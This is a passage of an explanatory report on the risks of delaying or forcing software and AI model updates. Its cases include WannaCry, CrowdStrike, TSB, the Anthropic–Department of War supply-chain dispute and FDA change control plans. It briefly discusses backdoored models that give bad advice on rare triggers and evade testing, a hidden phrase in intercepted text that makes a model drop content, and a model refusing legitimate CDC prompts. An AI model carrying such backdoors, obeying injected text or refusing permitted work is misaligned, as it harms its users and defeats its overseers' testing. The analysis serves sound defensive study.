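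Providers could lower that minimum by collecting requests for an old model and running them all in one hour each night. This would suit a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, but not somebody who wants to talk to a companion. Providers could also charge more. According to VentureBeat, developers were already paying twice as much for GPT-4o's input as for GPT-5.1's, and the same for its output. The customers who stayed with GPT-4o evidently thought the older model was worth paying more for, though its price doesn't show how much it cost to run.

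Anthropic has said it is exploring ways to keep selected models publicly available after retirement as it reduces the cost and complexity of doing so, and Claude Opus 3 remains available to subscribers. The expense is therefore a good argument against keeping every old model available on the standard terms, but a weaker one against offering slow, limited or more expensive access to a few of them.

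### Who pays?

Running costs are the easiest to charge to the people who want the old model. A developer who pays for dedicated capacity covers them directly. Under a flat subscription, other subscribers help pay for a model they don't use, and may wait longer for new models if chips are scarce. OpenAI could have charged GPT-4o's remaining users a higher fee, and some would surely have paid it.

When a frozen model loses accuracy, the errors often harm people other than the person who decided to keep it. The meter-reading firm avoids the work of testing a new model, while households get the wrong bills. The errors will affect the firm only if the households notice and complain.

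Known faults mostly endanger the model's own users, and an adult might reasonably accept some risk of flattery in exchange for company. That defence is weaker for a 17-year-old, or for someone whose judgement is failing because of delusions that the model encourages. People who never chose to talk to the model can suffer too. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to go ahead over ChatGPT's alleged role in the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself.

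Almost all the harm from weak defences against misuse falls on third parties. People who loved GPT-4o could offer to pay for its chips and sign a waiver for its effects on themselves, but they could not consent for a stranger whom another user might harass or defraud with its help. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping its filters up to date and giving access only to applicants it has checked.

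## What do infrastructure and legacy software show about delaying changes?

People who run power grids, water works and factories were arguing about updates long before people protested changes to chatbots. Their plants depend on operational technology, meaning computers that run physical processes, and a bad patch can stop production or injure someone. These operators have better reasons for caution than most users of AI models. But their experience also shows the risks of delaying updates, because attackers exploit unpatched flaws and old systems get harder to replace every year.

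### Why plant operators resist patches

Operators can't patch industrial systems as quickly as office computers, according to *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. One of several reasons it gives is that a plant running day and night has no break in which to restart its computers.

- Many industrial processes are continuous, so operators often have to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead.
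- Both the supplier and the operator have to test an update thoroughly. The operator may also have to revalidate the system, which means showing again that it does its job.
- Often only one company can service the equipment, and an operator may lose that company's support by installing outside software without its approval.
- Industrial equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers. Much of it runs operating systems for which the supplier no longer issues patches.
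- A failed change can be dangerous. A patch may close a security hole but also stop a control program from doing part of its work, which could be worse than the hole.

The guide still describes unpatched software as one of the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have. It tells operators to write down how they will learn about patches, test them and decide when to install them. It advises testing patches on equipment that isn't running the plant and installing them during planned shutdowns. If a patch has to wait, operators should choose "compensating controls", substitute protections that make the flaw harder to reach.

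Suppose a water works learns in March of a flaw in the software that controls its chlorine pumps, but its next planned shutdown is in September. While they wait to install the patch, its engineers could test it on a spare controller and disconnect the pumps' controllers from the office network. If they only waited, they would install the patch on the same day but leave the pumps exposed for six months.

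How long an industrial operator can safely delay a patch depends partly on how exposed the plant's computers are and whether it has a separate safety system. Industrial computers used to be isolated and run specialised software, which protected them even when nobody patched them. Stouffer and colleagues point out that many now use ordinary operating systems and connect to company networks, so a plant's good record may reflect an isolation that no longer exists. Many plants also have a separate safety system that shuts the process down when readings become dangerous. If that system is independent of the ordinary controls, a failed update to those controls is less likely to hurt anyone, so the operator can patch sooner.

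### WannaCry: a patch that hospitals had not installed

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, ransomware (malicious software that locks computers and demands payment), spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS). According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry infected 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and some other services, and 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution.

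Microsoft had released a patch for Windows 7 in March. On 17 March, eight weeks before the attack, NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts to install it, and it repeated the instruction on 28 April. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, so their owners could have protected them.

The disruption fell largely on patients. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, including those of at least 139 people with urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of physical harm to patients. In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that the attack had cost the health service about £92 million in lost output and IT work. A security researcher limited the damage by finding a way to stop the software from locking more machines on the evening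 of the attack.

Some trusts had a better excuse than others. About 5% of the health service's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in, and only their manufacturers could update them. Few people would want a hospital to throw away a working scanner.

But even trusts with a good reason to postpone the patch could have protected themselves. The National Audit Office found that they could have isolated the old equipment from their networks, although staff might have had to carry results around by hand. It also found that managing its internet-facing firewalls would have guarded any organisation against infection, whether or not it had patched its computers.

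WannaCry is weaker evidence against careful delay, because few trusts seem to have weighed the risks and decided to wait. NHS Digital found that trusts had generally not identified cyber-security as a risk to patients and tended to overestimate how ready they were for an attack. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them failed, but it had no power to make them improve. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic security practice could have prevented it (quoted in *NHS cyber attack*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator).

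### CrowdStrike: an update that reached everyone at once

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that monitors business computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent out new detection rules, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then they had disabled about 8.5 million machines, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

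The technical fault was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of the new rules required Falcon to check the 21st item in a list, but Falcon supplied only 20 items. The software tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon had never had to read it. The company's tests also accepted any value there, so they didn't expose the error, and the program that checked new rules was built on the wrong assumption that there would be 21 items.

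Four earlier rules of the same type had worked since March, and CrowdStrike lists this record among its reasons for trusting the new ones. People who oppose updates reason similarly when they argue that a system is safe because it has worked so far. In both cases, the record is good evidence only about conditions the system has already met. None of the four rules had made Falcon read the 21st item, so their success was not evidence of what would happen when a new rule did.

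Withdrawing the rules did not repair the machines that had already crashed, because someone had to fix each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to look for hospital services that had stopped responding, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as viewing medical scans or monitoring unborn babies. Most of the outages that could be timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

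Airlines, banks and emergency services also suffered. At a congressional hearing that September, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

CrowdStrike's customers could protect themselves against some bad updates by running the main Falcon software one or two versions behind the latest release. But this update contained detection rules, which went to everyone immediately, so computers running an older version could still have crashed. Similarly, in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded older Claude models as well as new ones for some customers.

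### Comparing the two failures

| | WannaCry, May 2017 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attack through a flaw that already had a patch | A faulty update |
| Timing | Eight weeks from the first NHS alert to the attack | 78 minutes from release to withdrawal |
| Machines affected | More than 200,000 | About 8.5 million |
| Hospitals | 80 of 236 English trusts infected or disrupted | Disruption detected at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals |
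| Effects on care | About 19,494 cancelled appointments in England | 239 services with a direct role in patient care disrupted |
| Cost | About £92 million for the NHS, by an official estimate | $5.4 billion, by one estimate |
| Main official or company finding | Basic security practice could have prevented it | Updates of this kind should go out in stages |

The two hospital figures are both 34% by coincidence. The English figure is the share of trusts that reported problems, while the American one is the share of hospitals where researchers detected a service failure from outside. Tully and colleagues studied only hospitals that used one company's records software, and could not confirm the cause of each failure.

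CrowdStrike's update hit roughly 40 times as many machines as WannaCry, but this doesn't show that updates are more dangerous than attacks. Nobody can count the attacks that patches have prevented, because an update that works attracts no attention. Microsoft says incidents as large as the CrowdStrike outage are infrequent, although it has an interest in persuading customers to install updates.

Eight weeks was too long for hospitals to leave the Windows flaw open without other protection. But CrowdStrike could have caught its mistake with a much shorter delay, because the faulty rule crashed computers soon after it arrived. If the company had first sent the rule to 1% of the affected machines, it might have stopped after crashing 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since customers are exposed to new attacks while they wait for new rules, but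 an extra hour or two of exposure would have harmed most of them far less than the outage did.

Official bodies drew much the same conclusion. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) described testing as essential before any change, including critical security patches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in *CrowdStrike outage*, told firms to test updates and consider releasing them to one group of users at a time. Swalwell reminded the hearing that the security company Symantec began releasing its updates gradually after a faulty one crashed customers' computers in 2007.

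A company that hosts an AI model can reverse a bad update more easily than CrowdStrike could. It can usually restore the old version on its own machines without anyone having to visit customers, although this can't undo what customers' software did with the bad answers. A company whose model runs inside customers' own equipment lacks this advantage.

### When the supplier offers only a patch

Operators who can't yet install a patch need to know what else would help, and suppliers often don't tell them. *I Can’t Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) examines a catalogue from CISA, the US agency for cyber-security and infrastructure, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue helps operators decide which flaws to deal with first, because more than 40,000 software flaws become public each year and only about 200 turn out to have been used in attacks.

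Huff and colleagues reviewed all 1,391 entries in the catalogue at the start of August 2025 and looked for advice from each supplier on what to do besides patching.

| What the supplier offered besides a patch | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Specific steps that an operator could take | 13.4% |
| Only general advice, such as a list of good practices | 5.0% |
| A security notice with no alternative to patching | 70.4% |
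| No security notice at all | 11.3% |

For nearly seven in eight flaws that attackers had used, suppliers offered no specific help to operators whose plants could not stop. This supports the operators' complaint that suppliers tell them to patch quickly without accounting for how plants work. It also weakens the case for waiting, because an operator with no substitute protection remains fully exposed until the patch is installed.

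The 13% figure covers the whole catalogue, not only industrial systems. Only two entries were explicitly for industrial control software, but Huff and colleagues estimate that 65.4% could plausibly affect an industrial site, because plants also use Windows, web browsers and firewalls. They based this estimate on categories that GPT-4o assigned. When two people checked the same entries, they agreed less often about alternatives to patching than about some other questions, probably because suppliers' advice was hard to find. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher than 13%, but an operator in a hurry would have the same trouble finding the advice.

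Protection can exist even when none has been recommended. The researchers studied how attackers exploit some of the flaws relevant to plants, and worked out 252 substitute measures for 198 of them. The most common was to divide a network into separate parts so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. They rated over half of the techniques highly effective, but this was their own judgement, and they say the field still needs tools to test such measures on real equipment. Suppliers know their products better than outsiders do, and could write much of this advice when they release a patch.

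### How AI has shortened the time for waiting

An operator who delays a patch until the next shutdown risks an attack on the flaw in the meantime. That risk grew in 2026 because AI systems can now find flaws and write attacks much faster. University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, by a former CISA official, compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with its predecessor. On a test involving the web browser Firefox, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, compared with two for the earlier model.

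Attacking a company also takes many steps after the first break-in. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*. No earlier model had completed it. Neither this test nor the Firefox one involved a power station or a factory, but many plants now run the same operating systems as offices and connect to office networks.

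Defenders have the same tools, and using them leads to more patches. ITPro reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations to prepare for a surge of updates as AI uncovers more flaws. He also advised them to improve their basic security, which would limit the damage from unpatched flaws.

Finding a flaw sooner helps only if the repair also reaches the plant sooner. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes two cases from 2026 that CISA coordinated. In both, AI-assisted review found serious flaws within a week in software that many other products include, and the software's maintainers began fixing them within a day.

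- One program handles medical images. Its maintainers began publishing repairs on 12 May, but the public warning came seven weeks later. They had still not issued a numbered release that hospitals' suppliers could adopt.
- The other carries control messages inside electrical substations. Its maintainers began publishing repairs on 8 May, and the finished release and the warning both came 76 days later.

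Agarwal, an engineer at the software company Rubrik, chose these two cases to make a point, so they can't show how long repairs usually take. Neither warning reported that anyone had used the flaws. But the cases do show how a slow repair can create its own danger. Once maintainers publish a repair, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, while operators may not know that the change matters. Agarwal cites a 2025 case in which the security firm Mandiant judged that attackers linked to China had probably studied a routine-looking release from the software company Ivanti. The attackers were exploiting the flaw by mid-March, weeks before Ivanti warned its customers.

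The plant's maintenance schedule then adds to the delay. Suppose a power company shuts down a substation for maintenance every six months. A finished patch that arrives at a random time will wait three months on average. With the 76 days in Agarwal's example, attackers would have about five and a half months to study the repair. The equipment's supplier would also need time to build the repair into its product and test it. Such a delay might have been an acceptable risk when few people could turn a repair into an attack, but AI has made that skill much more common.

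More patches also make each shutdown harder. If an operator has to install 20 patches in a window that used to hold five, the engineers have more to test beforehand and more possible causes to check if something fails. Operators are therefore right to object when they are simply told to patch faster, but the increase in patches also makes it more dangerous to do nothing.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, argues that isolating a system or temporarily shutting it down may sometimes be the most defensible response to a serious flaw. It advises companies to work out in advance how long each critical system could run safely while disconnected from the network. It also suggests deciding beforehand who may order an emergency shutdown, since a company that waits until a warning arrives to discuss this may lose days.

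A long record of safe operation is also weaker evidence than it used to be. A controller that has run for ten years without a break-in has mostly faced attackers who lacked these tools. It may be as reliable as before against ordinary wear and operator mistakes, but its record is weak evidence that it can withstand attacks that only recently became easy.

### How postponement makes the next change harder

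Governments have many legacy systems, which are old systems still in use that are hard to maintain, replace or secure. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office examined ten critical federal systems that needed modernising. They were about 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. In July 2025 it identified 11 that most needed replacing. Eight of them used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security flaws. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government departments had at least 228 legacy systems, and no fully funded plan to fix 120 of them.

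Few of these systems were hard to replace when they were new. For example, an agency might build a program to pay pensions, and its managers might decide every year that replacing it would be too risky.

1. The people who wrote the program retire. New staff can run it but don't know why it works as it does. The US Social Security Administration has had to rehire retired employees to maintain old programs.
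2. The written instructions go out of date. Programmers make urgent changes when the law changes, and don't always record them. After some years the only complete description of the rules is the program itself.
3. More systems attach. The tax office starts to take data from the pension program, and then so do local councils and banks. Some of them adapt to its errors, as the meter-reading firm did when it told its model to round up.
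4. Suppliers withdraw. They stop selling spare parts and issuing patches, so the agency has to find substitutes or pay for special support.
5. The change itself grows. An agency that skips four upgrades has to make the equivalent of five at once, with more connections to test and fewer people who understand them.

If each connected system needs two weeks of joint testing, replacing a legacy program takes eight weeks of testing when four systems depend on it and more than a year when 30 do. Managers who warn that replacement is risky therefore have a stronger case each year as more systems are connected, partly because they and their predecessors delayed it.

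The health service went through some of these steps with Windows XP. In 2014 the government told trusts to make plans to stop using it, and offered help with security until April 2015. Two years later some trusts still depended on it, partly because they could not always separate it from the applications and services built on it. Merged trusts also told the National Audit Office that they struggled to combine their computer systems and to run many versions of Windows.

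An organisation can slow this process without replacing everything by keeping the instructions current, training new staff before the old ones leave, and making smaller upgrades. Replacing a system costs money and diverts staff, so age alone is a poor reason to do it, and an old program that is isolated, well understood and still supported may be worth keeping for years.

### TSB: a replacement that failed

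Operators who fear a large replacement can point to TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers. TSB still ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, until April 2018, when it moved to a new platform built by the technology arm of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail, causing problems in every branch and in telephone, online and mobile banking. TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 regulators fined it £48.65 million for managing the risks of the move poorly.

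The old systems had been working until that weekend, and many customers would have been better off that year if TSB had kept them. TSB was well funded and had years to prepare, yet it still failed badly, so the fear of replacing old systems is more than habit.

But TSB could hardly have kept renting its systems from a competitor forever, and its mistakes were in how it made the change. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for the bank's board, found that TSB had moved most of its customers in a single step. Engineers had also tested the platform under heavy use in only one of its two data centres. If TSB had moved customers in groups, it would have had to pay for two systems for longer, but most people could have kept using the old one while engineers repaired the new one.

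## Who may change a model that a government depends on?

TSB could at least decide when to move its customers, but a government that uses an AI model depends on the company that trains each new version, and that company may object to what officials do with it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, cited this risk as one of its reasons for excluding Anthropic from its supply chain.

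The dispute began over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Officials also argued that a supplier with such objections might alter the model or switch it off while soldiers were relying on it.

### What the department feared

The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, since March 2025. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

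The reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Judge Rita Lin quotes the memo in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

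Michael's main example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic did not act to stop this use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

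The general worry is reasonable even if the example is weak. Suppose a unit has trained for months with a model that summarises sensor reports. If the model starts refusing some requests on the night of an operation, or puts the most urgent report last, nobody has time to rewrite the prompt. The meter-reading firm can correct a wrong bill the next month, but a commander may have only minutes to notice a mistake. Even a better model could be dangerous that night if the soldiers had learned to work around the old one's faults.

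Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes the buyer's side, arguing that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical tool. Thayer's policy institute supported the government in court.

### What Anthropic could change

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael described. Once it has supplied a model to the department or a defence contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down the model, and it can't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

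Anthropic also said it can't update Claude the way companies update ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one entirely. The table shows what each party could do under this arrangement.

| Action | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Train a new version | Anthropic |
| Test it before use | The department and outside cloud providers |
| Approve it for use | The department |
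| Remove the model from military systems | The department and its contractors |
| Correct the weights of the model already in use | Nobody, except by replacing the model |

The government produced no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later was only about the risk from model updates. In a later filing, the government said the department was worried that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into the next version, and that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

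Judge Lin treated the shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. Officials may instead have learned how the system worked and dropped a mistaken claim. Either way, the remaining claim was the more plausible one, because Anthropic does decide what goes into each new version.

Anthropic's answer applies only to the classified systems. In its ordinary service, it can still change the filters and routing around a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Both sides can cite the episode, because a supplier's restrictions interfered with legitimate government work and the supplier then helped fix the problem.

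### Can testing find a hidden change?

The department and cloud providers test every new Claude model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic, which doesn't run or supervise these tests, argued that they let the department catch an unwanted change before anyone relies on the new version.

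Thorough testing is a good answer to ordinary regressions. Xu and Wu found that a single test run misses many of them, so the department would need to repeat its tests many times.

Testing works less well against deliberate sabotage. Suppose somebody trained a model to give bad advice on one prompt in 10,000. A tester who tried 1,000 random prompts would have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. A saboteur could also tie the bad advice to something that testers are unlikely to try, such as the name of a particular town. Testers can improve their odds by testing the situations they expect the model to face, but they can't try everything.

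However, every supplier poses this risk. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings can't readily be inspected. It said it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's conduct, including its criticism of the department in the press. The government had been auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but did not claim to have found any. The danger of hidden changes is therefore a strong reason to test all military models carefully, but a much weaker reason to exclude one supplier without evidence that it is more likely to cheat.

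### How two courts ruled

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that it was aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

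On updates, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that fear about later versions of Claude did not create an emergency, because the department decides when to install a new model. Officials therefore had time to hear Anthropic's side before they acted. Nothing in the record showed that they had considered a milder measure. The court did not order the department to keep using Claude, and said the department was free to choose another supplier.

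The second law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) can review exclusions under it. On 25 September 2026, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This law's definition of supply chain risk is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, including during its maintenance or retirement, to deny or disrupt its function.

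Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, dealt with the fear of supplier changes in several steps:

1. To "manipulate" a product means only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, so the law doesn't require a bad motive.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested.
3. Anthropic may have no "kill switch" for a model already in use, but it shapes the behaviour of each new version.
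4. The department will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion.
5. The department could therefore treat Claude as a risk even though Anthropic can't reach the copies it has already delivered.

The fourth step is convincing. Anthropic's promise that a delivered model can't change protects the department only until it needs a newer one, and an army that refused every new version would fall behind. But the same argument applies to every AI company, because they all shape their models through training and their customers all eventually need new ones. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", but both descriptions would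 also fit any rival's model.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude by the department's main contractors. Such an inquiry would have been slow and expensive, but the department could instead have kept the version it had approved while it tested any replacement more strictly.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in an opinion that was entirely about what the law means, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case. Henderson read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. On that reading, a supplier that secretly altered Claude would be a supply chain risk, but one that openly refused certain uses would not. She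 had told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Henderson's distinction is useful for judging changes to a model. If a supplier announces that its next version will refuse a certain task, the buyer can test that version, reject it or look elsewhere. If the change is secret, the buyer has none of these choices. The majority's reading treats announced and secret changes alike when defining a risk, although the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available.

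The broad reading could also discourage some useful corrections. Suppose a supplier finds that its model gives dangerously poor advice about disarming explosives and trains the next version to decline such requests. Even with good motives, the supplier would be controlling the product so as to deny a function. Officials would probably welcome the correction, but the supplier would have to trust them not to call it manipulation.

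The two rulings don't formally conflict, because the laws differ, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed Judge Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

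### Who corrects a model that its maker cannot reach?

Anthropic's lack of access reassures a buyer who fears interference, but it also prevents Anthropic from repairing a faulty model once the department has installed it. Someone on the government's side has to notice the fault, report it and install the replacement. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it may not learn of a problem unless the department describes it.

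Suppose an intelligence office uses a frozen model to translate intercepted radio messages. The enemy starts calling its drones "swallows", and the model translates the word as birds. The office can fix this without involving Anthropic by adding a list of code words to the prompt.

Suppose the staff discover that a phrase hidden in an intercepted message can make the model leave out the rest of the text. They could filter out that phrase, but the enemy might find another. A lasting repair might need a new model, which only Anthropic can train and only the department can approve. Until a new model is approved, the office can keep using the faulty one with extra checks or go back to human translators.

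A government that stops its supplier from changing a model has to take on some of the supplier's work. It needs people who can monitor the model, test replacements quickly and withdraw the model if necessary. If such a government took a year to approve each version, it would be safe from sudden changes, but its staff would spend that year using a model with faults that Anthropic might already have fixed.

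The restrictions behind the dispute also depended partly on updates. Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was in part that Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given what a mistake might cost. If that is the objection, a better model might one day remove it, whereas freezing the current model would leave the reason for the restriction in place. (Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also about inadequate laws, which no update can fix.)

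The department needed continuity even after it decided to leave. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Other customers who lose a model want similar continuity, though few can order a company to provide it.

Replacing Claude throughout the military would also be a much larger change than an ordinary update. Trade associations told the California court that contractors faced disrupted work and might have to re-engineer what they sell to the government. Every prompt adapted to Claude would need testing on another company's model. The department may think this is worthwhile if it can't trust Anthropic, but its staff would go through the kind of disruption they feared from the supplier.

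### The draft purchasing clause

A contract can address some of these problems before a dispute arises. In March 2026 the federal government drafted a purchasing clause for AI that would require suppliers to give it access to the new version of a model alongside the old one for 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. The government revised the draft in June, so contracts may not require these periods now.

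Side-by-side access to the old and new versions is more useful than a warning alone, because an agency can send the same requests to both, find the answers that got worse and adjust its prompts while still relying on the old one. The notice periods AI companies usually promise are often longer, but they apply to retirements and don't cover every change to a model in service.

A well-prepared team can run a serious test in fifteen days. Xu and Wu collected all their answers within that time, but a computer could grade them. An agency that needs doctors or lawyers to judge the answers would get through far fewer, and it would still have to fix any problems it found. An agency that starts writing its test cases on the day the new version arrives could easily use up both periods before it learns anything.

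Changes to AI models are hard to classify as major or minor, because a small edit can have a large effect. One example is the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026. A supplier that classified changes by the amount of text altered would call that one minor. It would be safer to classify changes by how much they alter the model's answers on tests that the supplier and the government have agreed on.

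Waiting periods also delay repairs. If attackers were already using a flaw in the old version, a 30-day comparison period would let them keep using it for that time. Such a clause therefore needs an emergency exception that lets the supplier act at once if it explains the change and lets the agency run its tests afterwards. For a military system that the supplier can't reach, the department would have to make emergency changes itself, so it should decide in advance who may approve them.

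### When a change happens, and whether it happens

The draft clause assumes that the supplier will change the model, and gives the government time to prepare. The department's case against Anthropic rested on a similar assumption. Its lawyers ended up arguing about updated versions, and the majority in Washington reasoned that the department would need them. Neither side asked for Claude to stay unchanged, although reliability was much discussed in the case. Anthropic accepted that the department should test each version and decide whether to install it.

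Demanding control over when a model changes is different from demanding that it never change. A commander who wants no changes during an operation has a good reason, but it lasts only until the operation ends. The department can meet that need by keeping an approved version in place, testing the next one beside it and switching to it on a date the department chooses. Refusing all changes would also block the repair for the hidden-phrase attack and every later repair.

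The department's lawyers were right that control over timing is limited. The department can turn down a version it distrusts, but it can't decide what Anthropic puts into the next one. If it rejects a release, it has to either persuade Anthropic to train a different one or buy from another company, and in the meantime its staff have to work with the old model's faults.

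## Do safety rules discourage updates?

A military buyer can turn down a new version of a model, and safety regulators have a similar power over products such as medical devices. They generally authorise the version the maker tested, and the maker needs permission before changing it significantly. This rule makes sense because retraining can introduce new mistakes, but it can also give the maker a reason to leave a known weakness in place.

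Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and learns that the software misses more cases on images from a new brand of scanner. Retraining the model would cost $50,000 and take a month, but a regulator's review would add $200,000 and six months. (These figures are invented.) If few customers own that scanner, the company may decide not to retrain the model, or may wait until it has other changes to submit with it.

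The company may also face little official pressure to act. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that the adverse event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because companies don't have to report one. A company therefore has to deal with the FDA if it changes its device, but may not have to if it lets the device slowly get worse.

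### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission to the FDA only if a change affects a medical device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily meet that test. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised the FDA to approve some changes in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

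This is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits it with the application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, as does the current version (2025). The X-ray company could fill in the three parts as follows.

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists each planned change and the performance it expects. It might propose to retrain the same model on scans from new hospitals and scanner brands. It also has to state whether the software will make the change automatically or a person will approve it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the company can test.
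- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. For example, the new version might have to detect 90% of collapsed lungs on the new scanners and lose no more than one percentage point on the old ones. The test scans must be separate from the training scans, and should generally come from different hospitals.
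- **Impact assessment.** The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how its tests will control the risks. Here the main benefit is better detection at the new hospitals, and the main risk is that the model gets worse at the old ones.

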